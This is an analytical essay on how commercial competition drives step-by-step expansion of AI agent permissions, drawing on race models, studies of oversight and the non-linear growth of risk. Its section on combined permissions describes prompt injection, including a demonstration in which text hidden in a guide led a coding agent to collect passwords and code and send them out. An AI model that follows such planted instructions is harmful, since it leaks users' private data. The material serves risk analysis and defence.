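# Commercial incentives and the step-by-step expansion of AI agent autonomy: can gradual deployment keep the risks controllable?

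## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. It can open a faulty program, change it and run it again, rather than only explain what is wrong, as a chatbot would. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. Companies often expand in steps what an agent is allowed to do, looking at the results of one step before taking the next. This is called gradual, staged or iterative deployment, and people disagree about whether it keeps the risks controllable.

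Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows what the steps can look like. At its most restricted, it can only read a software project's files. The user may then let it edit those files, then run commands, including ones that install or delete things, and then access the internet. Spending money is a further step. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe have launched a protocol that lets agents open cloud accounts, buy subscriptions and register web addresses without a person entering card details. An agent may also start other agents and give them part of the work, so the user has several to watch.

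Each of these is a permission, meaning a kind of action or access that someone lets an agent use. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's Manual mode shows one before most edits, commands and network connections. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent proposes to run a project's tests. The user can refuse, allow this once, or approve more than this one action by allowing the same command from now on or switching to "auto mode". In auto mode, a second AI model reviews most actions in the user's place. Auto mode is now the starting mode for ordinary sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which also warns that the mode does not guarantee safety.

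Monitoring means that people or other AI models watch what agents do so that someone can stop or correct harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Unlike approval, it may come after the action.

### Autonomy and its levels

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it, and capability is what it could do. Permissions are separate from both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. It has high autonomy but can affect very little. Another agent might have many tools but stop for its user's advice at every step. A company can therefore widen an agent's freedom by giving it a new tool or by removing the approval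 prompt for a tool it already has.

Feng and colleagues sort autonomy into five levels and name each after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | Role of the user | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests searches and summarises what the user is reading |
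| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks which literature deserves a closer look |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | The agent requests a login and confirms the report's format |
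| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report |

Products on the market already span the range of autonomy levels. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers agents available at the end of 2025, chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at 4 or 5. Two of the five browser agents gave the user no way to intervene between the request and the result.

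Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from capability. Their example is built to show this, since the model, the tools and the computer stay the same at all five levels and only the user's role changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds some evidence from real use. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models can hardly be the whole explanation. However, the length of a stretch is only a rough proxy for autonomy, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

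So a developer can choose a low level of autonomy for a very capable agent, but a developer with competitors may not keep choosing it.

### Four premises

The argument against trusting in gradual steps has four premises.

1. Each widening of permissions or autonomy pays the firm that makes it.
2. Rivals can copy the widening, so restraint costs sales.
3. Risk does not rise in proportion to what the agent may do. A later step can add much more expected harm than an earlier one that looked the same size.
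4. Good results at one step do not reveal the danger of the next.

If all four premises hold, a firm can take only steps that look reasonable, each after a good record at the previous one, and still end up with a level of risk it would have refused at the outset. The argument depends heavily on premise 4, because without it the firm would see the danger coming and, since accidents drive customers away, would have a selfish reason to stop. Without premise 3, any surprise would be small. The first two premises explain why a firm might not wait to find out whether the next step is safe.

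Premise 1 starts from the fact that supervising an agent takes up the time it should save. The University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to a passenger who had to specify every action on the way. Investors add to the pressure. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes companies that must show returns on enormous spending. How profitable it is to widen an agent's autonomy also depends on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* points out that where several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others, and it recommends that at least one human or organisation be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. If nobody is accountable, the firm keeps the revenue while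 other people carry part of the risk.

Shopping agents are a fair test of the first two premises. In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues observed in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that technology companies had held back from agents that make purchases autonomously, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents buy things on a user's card. The user approves every purchase for now, but OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance, as The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Rivals already offered shopping agents, among them Meta, whose agent Muse has more than 10 million users.

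Companies are moving in the direction the argument predicts, though most of the revenue has yet to arrive. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no share of the transactions at first, and The Indian Express adds that DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents. A firm that stayed out of this market would have lost little so far, so expected sales seem to be enough to motivate companies. However, competition had not removed the approval step at launch.

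Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, give the fullest statement of premises 3 and 4. They collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys and news articles, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how giving agents more control affects each value. They found that risks to privacy, security and safety rise with autonomy, while for efficiency and helpfulness both benefits and risks rise. They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, a better balance of benefits and risks.

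This is a conceptual analysis, and it does more to show that risk rises with autonomy than to show how fast. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that risk can rise out of proportion to autonomy. The paper does offer a mechanism for that claim, which is that operations that seem safe one by one may combine into something harmful. An agent that can only read private files can do limited damage, as can one that can only send messages, but an agent with both permissions can send the files to a stranger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds a second mechanism, that people become less able to monitor, understand and correct agents as the agents grow more capable and gain broader access to tools. Expanding an agent's autonomy would then make failures both worse and harder to catch.

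On premise 4, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a system which is right most of the time is more likely to be wrongly trusted when it is wrong. On this view, a good record would itself do some harm by making users less careful. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. They make the related point that a new tool or working environment can invalidate a certificate, since either can change how the agent behaves.

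The two papers disagree about which agents are too dangerous. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at or near the top of the scale Mitchell and colleagues use, whether or not the user approves each command. For Feng and colleagues, an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, however capable it is. They would also consider level 5 acceptable in some settings, such as a simulation from which nothing can leak out. Mitchell and colleagues don't object to small steps as such, but they think no record at the lower levels could justify the last one.

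### The case for small steps, and what it requires

Defenders of gradual deployment reply that nobody can predict how an agent will fail with real users, real files and odd requests, so someone has to let it act and watch what happens. Small steps limit the harm from each failure, and developers can use what they learn to improve the safeguards for the next step. Defenders add that waiting is also risky, because capability keeps growing and whoever eventually grants the permission will grant it to a stronger system, without experience of how weaker ones used it. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the current gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. From a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, the company estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some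 way, and 0.8% were irreversible. It holds that good oversight does not require a person to approve every action, as long as someone can intervene when it matters.

In this argument, a firm expands an agent's permissions only as fast as its knowledge allows, and it can also reduce them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes that autonomy should increase only when controls become stronger. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for its safety weakens and restoring it when the evidence recovers.

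It is a strong case, but it holds only under certain conditions.

1. Someone sees the failures.
2. The early failures are survivable.
3. The early failures resemble the later ones.
4. The firm or the user can reverse a step in time.

Condition 1 fails if people stop looking or have nothing to look at. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an AI reviewer they had little control over. Earlier research they cite found that people who face too many prompts grant too much permission. Records of what agents did are also patchy. Only 10 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues gave users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning.

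Condition 2 concerns the size of the worst early failure, and Anthropic cautions that its averages can hide the riskiest uses. In its sample, the 0.8% of actions classified as irreversible comes to about 8,000. An irreversible action may be as minor as an email to a customer, so the count is a poor measure of the damage. The estimates also come from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which classified the actions with a limited view of the systems around them. If premise 3 is true, it threatens condition 2 directly, because the first serious failure may then be far larger than anything before it.

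Premise 4 in effect denies condition 3. Nearly half of the actions in the same sample were in software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Experience with code edits may carry over poorly to payments or medical records, where mistakes are different and may harm someone other than the user.

Condition 4 covers both the action and the permission. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. An off-switch helps only while there is still harm to prevent, and 4 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on their own with no documented way to stop them. Withdrawing a permission can be technically easy. For example, Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its own servers, and Claude Code then goes back to asking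 the user. Withdrawing it is harder commercially, because by then customers may have arranged their work around the permission and a rival may still offer it.

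## Why competition rewards each further step

A firm that keeps an approval step after its rivals have dropped theirs may lose customers, so how cautious it can be depends partly on what they do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this dependence with a small mathematical model. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the model also fits other contests in which precautions slow competitors down and finishing first matters a lot.

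### A race between developers

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For companies, e is roughly the part of the prize that a loser misses. The maximum skill score, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which matters little if µ is 10 but outweighs any difference in skill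 if µ is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team gains by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), which is the equilibrium unless that figure is above 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety.

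With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take no risks, while five still produce a 60% risk.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know their own capability cut safety if they are weak, to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows, and a close rival leaves it little room. For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

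| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for instance, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

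The market for agents looks most like the last row of the table, since companies can try out each other's products. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others, which is close to what critics fear when companies widen agents' permissions one at a time. However, the modelled race has a single winner and ends if there is a disaster, while several firms can sell coding agents at once and keep competing after an agent wipes a customer's files. The model also assumes that caution slows teams down, so it isn't evidence for that claim. Its most useful result here is that teams cut safety even though they would lose everything they hoped to win if a disaster happened.

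### How people behave in such a race

The Anh Han and colleagues have published race models since 2020. Many use evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population of players. In these models too, the prospect of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each player, and regulation and other incentives change how common it becomes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) then had people play such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

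The analysis covers 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

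In two of the three groups, players were clearly better off if both were cautious. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. People still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then searched the data for other patterns and found that people responded to their rivals. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests.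 When both players had just played Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

These patterns emerged from a search, so they should be tested again on new players. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would be without one. It does make copying a plausible mechanism, and premise 2 depends on copying.

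*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later paper that Han also worked on, put language models into similar races. The models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. In groups of three to five, the effect of a player's position did not change steadily with group size. A two-player race may therefore be a poor guide to a market with five competitors.

### The rising price of a human check

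A second argument is that competition matters more as agents take over more of the work, because caution then holds a firm back more, even if the firm never adds a check. This argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about computers from 1967, which is that speeding up one part of a process has a limited benefit because the rest takes as long as before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the law to companies that use agents to develop AI.

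If agents take over a share p of a job and do it almost instantly, the job takes 1 − p of its former time, a speed-up of 1/(1 − p). The last column of this table shows what a firm gains at each stage by also dropping a five-hour human check.

| Share agents do | Human hours left of 100 | Speed-up | Further gain from dropping a five-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times | 11% faster |
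| 80% | 20 | 5 times | 33% faster |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times | twice as fast |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times | no human time left |

The check is the same in every row, but it goes from being a small part of the job to being the only thing that delays it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this happening to the company's own programmers, for whom reviewing code became the new bottleneck once AI was producing so much of it.

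Amdahl's law covers only time, not the value of a check or the cost of an error. Suppose that each finished job earns a firm $1,000, that more jobs are always waiting, and that the five-hour check catches every serious error. In a 100-hour job, the check takes a twentieth of the time, so it is worth keeping if it prevents more than $50 of losses per job on average. Once automation cuts the job to ten hours, the check takes half the time and has to prevent more than $500. If one job in a hundred would go wrong without the check, the error it prevents has to cost more than $5,000 in the 100-hour job and more than $50,000 in the ten-hour job. Some checks could easily remain worth keeping at the higher threshold, such as approval before an agent deletes a customer's database, but approval before each routine edit probably would not.

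The law also applies only to checks that delay the work. Monitoring can run while the agent works, and some actions are easy to undo. The pressure therefore falls mostly on advance approval, the only kind of check that can stop an irreversible action before it happens.

Pistillo and colleagues support the argument with Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Eliminating all the waiting would make a session five times as fast, but a firm would gain less than that by removing approval prompts. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, the figure covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that work without an employee directing them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents wait for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as for approvals. An idle agent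 also holds up little work if the employee is busy with another one. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them.

Employees' attention is the scarcer resource. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Supervision is becoming a larger part of the work, as we would expect from the argument, but a firm could make it more efficient instead of doing less of it.

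A company loses most by delaying when the winner of the race may stay ahead for good. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". This corresponds to a high e in the race model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to eventually hand over every stage of AI research to AI, although people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

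### What developers and experts report

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents why they leave risks unaddressed. They interviewed 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams, for about an hour each. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, explained the ranking, and mapped the causes, consequences and safeguards for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

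The most common obstacle was engineering cost, which 22 of the 35 raised. Fifteen said that a risk belonged to another team or was outside their responsibility. Twelve described safeguards that made the agent perform worse, ten said that safeguards competed with other business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One developer said of an agent's tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

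This supports premise 1 better than premise 2. The developers often reduced risk by making the agent less autonomous or less flexible, which removed some of what customers were paying for. But they hardly mentioned rivals. Competition may explain the deadlines and priorities, but the two most common obstacles, engineering cost and unclear responsibility, would exist even in a firm with no competitors. The evidence is also limited because the sample comes from a single company and includes only people who had already worked on reducing risks. Developers who had never tried might have given other reasons or never considered the question.

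*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Of the 24 risks, "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. The term means that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that this would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study.

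These percentages are the experts' beliefs, and they may be rather high, since even with such measures the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The question also covered every kind of AI and races between states. The comparison between risks is more informative than the percentages. It suggests that the experts consider competition as severe a danger as cyberattacks and weapons, and think ordinary policy could reduce it considerably.

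### When caution pays

If customers, courts or insurers punish a careless firm, restraint can be the profitable choice, and the first two premises fail. The interviews at IBM also contain evidence for this. Thirteen developers prioritized risks that might put users off, eleven prioritized risks of breaking regulations, and nine prioritized risks that mattered to clients or to current business goals. One said that clients in regulated or high-stakes settings wanted a record of every step the agent took. A bank that blocks agents from its customers' accounts puts similar pressure on developers, who must earn its trust before they can sell there.

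Cautious buyers work best as a check when they would suffer the damage themselves, can inspect the product and can switch to another supplier. A company that buys an agent to manage its own servers meets the first condition and often the other two. An approval prompt before each deletion may help the supplier sell to such a company. Shoppers would also notice unwanted purchases, which may be one reason OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with approval for every purchase.

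Reputation extends this to buyers who cannot inspect anything, as long as failures become public and people can tell whose product failed. That is often difficult with agents. Sixteen of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and eight worried about unclear responsibility for what an agent did. One described a system combined from parts built by different teams, which made it hard to tell whose part had failed.

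Liability matters most where the victim is not a customer. Suppose an agent sends someone's medical records to the wrong address. That person never chose the agent and cannot punish its maker by switching to another, but a court can make the maker pay. A model by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests why this could change behaviour. It has a population of players with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When players' own maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did well. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival. Liability moves a firm towards the high-risk case by turning harm to others into a risk of its own. The experiment gives less reason for confidence, since real players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%.

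Courts can also take only what a firm has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion is deciding whether to grant an AI agent a permission that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $10 million. If the permission would bring in $50 million, the firm gains by granting it. Raising the legal penalty for damage on that scale would not change the firm's decision, because the firm could not pay the existing one.

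Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer that has to cover large losses has a reason to charge more for risky permissions and to demand safeguards, so the firm pays for some of the risk before any accident. But insurers usually base prices on past claims, and a new permission has none. They also cap payouts, so the largest losses may remain uncovered.

Saeri and colleagues' panel saw the same separation between those who can prevent harm and those who suffer it. The experts rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators, the most responsibility for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, where someone takes more risk because others bear the harm. A developer that slows down bears the losses alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. Saeri and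 colleagues note that other dangerous industries address this problem with binding standards, enforcement and liability, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

Market forces should therefore restrain some permissions much better than others. If an agent can edit only a customer's own files, most of the risk falls on someone who can complain, sue or leave. Letting it contact strangers or act on other people's websites shifts more of the risk to people who have no contract and may not know which agent harmed them. Penalties also deter a firm least when it is losing the race, because a firm that expects to fail unless it catches up has little to lose from a lawsuit or an angry customer.

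## Why equal steps in permission may bring unequal steps in risk

According to premise 3, risk is non-linear, meaning that expected harm grows faster than the permissions or the amount of use that produce it. If risk instead rose in proportion to what agents may do, doubling their work would double the damage, and even a firm falling behind its competitors could use the harm from its last step to estimate the harm from its next.

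### The proportional case

Suppose that each action an agent takes has a 0.001 chance of failing, regardless of what happened before it. The expected number of failures then grows in proportion to the number of actions, from 0.1 in 100 actions to 1 in 1,000. If each failure costs $50 to fix, the expected cost rises from $5 to $50, which a firm could plan for. The chance of at least one failure in N actions is 1 − 0.999^N, which rises from 9.5% to 63% over the same range. That increase can look like runaway risk, but it reflects the same proportional growth in expected failures.

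*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the same idea to the length of a task. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and it would reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found a wider gap, with agents reaching 80% success only on tasks a quarter to a sixth as long. Later analyses also found that success fell more slowly with length than a constant risk predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk per minute declines as a task goes on.

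If so, longer runs would add less risk than their length suggests. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish this. Suppose the risk per minute stays constant within each task but is higher in hard tasks than in easy ones. At greater lengths, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones. The combined curve then flattens even though no task became safer as the agent worked on it.

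Zhao uses repeated runs instead. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, two successes on the same one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the risk rises as the work goes on, success on the two-hour task is less likely. In one release of METR's data, the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, showed this pattern of rising risk. In the next release, the pattern was no longer clear for any of ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. Neither release showed clear evidence of falling risk for any model.

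The comparison assumes that a two-hour task is a longer version of a one-hour task, which cannot be tested with these data. An agent can also fail a benchmark task without doing damage. Proportional risk therefore remains a reasonable starting assumption for ordinary errors, and some further mechanism is needed to explain non-linear risk.

### Permissions that combine

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known example, an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to content an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. An attacker can steal data this way only when all three conditions are present, because the agent must have private data, read the attacker's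 instructions, and be able to send the data out.

The extra risk comes from the combination of permissions, so it appears when the company grants the last one, whichever that is. Suppose an assistant has read a company's files and incoming email for a year without trouble, and the company now lets it send messages. That year is no evidence about the risk of data theft through those messages, because the assistant couldn't send any before.

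Willison describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor hid text in an online guide that Google's coding tool Antigravity would read. The text led the tool's model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a web browser. Reading the guide, opening the workspace and visiting a website are each routine for a coding agent.

The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of permissions. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the tenth adds 9 of those pairs and 36 of those groups. Most combinations are harmless, but a firm that reviews permissions one at a time examines none of them.

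Defences have improved. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and even if all 720 had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker whose text reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 40 times. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like an ordinary part of the job. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A good reviewer reduces the risk added by the last permission, but only for attacks that the reviewer recognises.

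### Failures that cause more failures

An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output of that edit may mislead it again. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

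λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of incidents that no earlier incident triggered, and the sum runs over all earlier incidents. The function φ gives the extra rate that an incident at time tᵢ contributes, which fades over time. Adding up φ over all later times gives n, the average number of incidents that one incident triggers directly. Each of those triggers n more on average, so a cluster that starts with one incident has an average size of 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n) when n is below 1.

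| n | Average incidents in a cluster | Average if n rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | No finite average |

A small increase in n that adds little damage when n is 0.5 doubles the damage when n is 0.9. Wider permissions could plausibly raise n. If an agent can only read files, a misreading ends up in an answer that a person may question. If it can also edit, run and publish code, it can build on its own mistake several times before anyone checks its work.

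Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier incidents help to predict later ones. They took 163 sessions in five projects from AgentLogs, a collection of records of coding agents working on the software platform GitHub, and identified 161 errors, each either a false statement about the project or an invalid action. They fitted two models to 85 of the sessions, one that took past errors into account and one that didn't, then tested both on the other 78. The model that used past errors predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, a unit of log-likelihood, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This is an average improvement in likelihood of a factor of about 1.2 for each of the 52 errors in the test sessions.

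A similar pattern appeared in ODCV-Bench, a set of tests that give agents conflicting goals and constraints. In 950 runs by 12 models, 270 of 9,017 decisions contained a failure such as a malformed command. Memory improved the predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

Errors seem to cluster, but the evidence is thin. Only eight of the 78 AgentLogs test sessions contained more than one error, and on an earlier, smaller test set the gain in timing was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and their labels provisional. They also note that a difficult task can produce a cluster of errors without any error causing another. Zhao found much the same problem in the curves for task length. Neither analysis estimates n, so n for real agents could be near 0.1, where feedback barely matters, or near 0.9.

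An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which Yan and colleagues cite, is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Inserting wrong earlier steps into a model's context made it less accurate on later steps. This happened with small and large models, but not with the versions that reason at length before answering. The tendency of errors to cause more errors may therefore be a weakness of some models rather than a permanent feature of agents.

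### Human attention that does not grow

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions goes wrong, and a reviewer can check 500 actions a day and catches every error among them. If the agent takes 500 actions a day or fewer, no error escapes review. At 1,000 actions, an average of 0.5 errors a day escape, and at 2,000 actions, 1.5 do. Doubling the actions triples the errors that escape, although the agent is as reliable as before. Far above the limit, escaped errors grow nearly in proportion to actions, so the danger is greatest for a firm that judges the next step by its experience below the limit.

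The number of actions a reviewer can check also depends on the type of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that software mistakes usually surface quickly because a computer can test the result. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to check it against, so an early error can affect every later step. If checking a legal document takes ten times as long as checking a code edit, the reviewer's limit falls from 500 actions to 50.

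Real reviewers also miss errors well below any such limit, and Willison reports a test in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command. A firm can hire more reviewers or have AI models do the checking, so the amount of attention need not stay fixed. However, more spending cannot always extend what a supervisor can control. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that work within one organisation from those that deal with other organisations under shared rules, or with strangers on the open internet. At each wider stage, new kinds of failure appear and other parties hold more of the controls. For example, a company can stop its own purchasing agent but not the seller's agent.

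### Harm that nobody can undo

A new permission can raise risk steeply even if the agent fails no more often, because each failure can cost much more. Correcting a wrong edit to a file with a backup might cost $10, while deleting the only copy of a customer database might cost $100,000. If the agent gets either action wrong once in 1,000 times, the expected loss is one cent per edit and $100 per deletion. A company could learn from ten thousand successful edits that the agent rarely makes mistakes, but not how much a mistake would cost once the agent can delete data.

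This is also why a small share of irreversible actions can account for most of the expected harm. If errors were equally likely in all actions but did 1,000 times as much harm in the 0.8% that Anthropic classified as irreversible, that 0.8% would account for 89% of the expected harm. The multiplier is invented, and nobody can calculate the real share without data on the harm such errors do. A firm may not have that data until the first serious error has happened, because serious errors are rare.

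Irreversibility also limits the usual remedy of letting a person take over when things start to go wrong. Yan and colleagues model such handovers but exclude critical incidents, which may need an immediate override. If an action takes effect at once and cannot be undone, a person can control it only by approving or rejecting it in advance.

### A loss of control with no jump

Risk might also build up without any large step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power.

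Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs educated workers and willing taxpayers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, and so does the bargaining power behind strikes and spending. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

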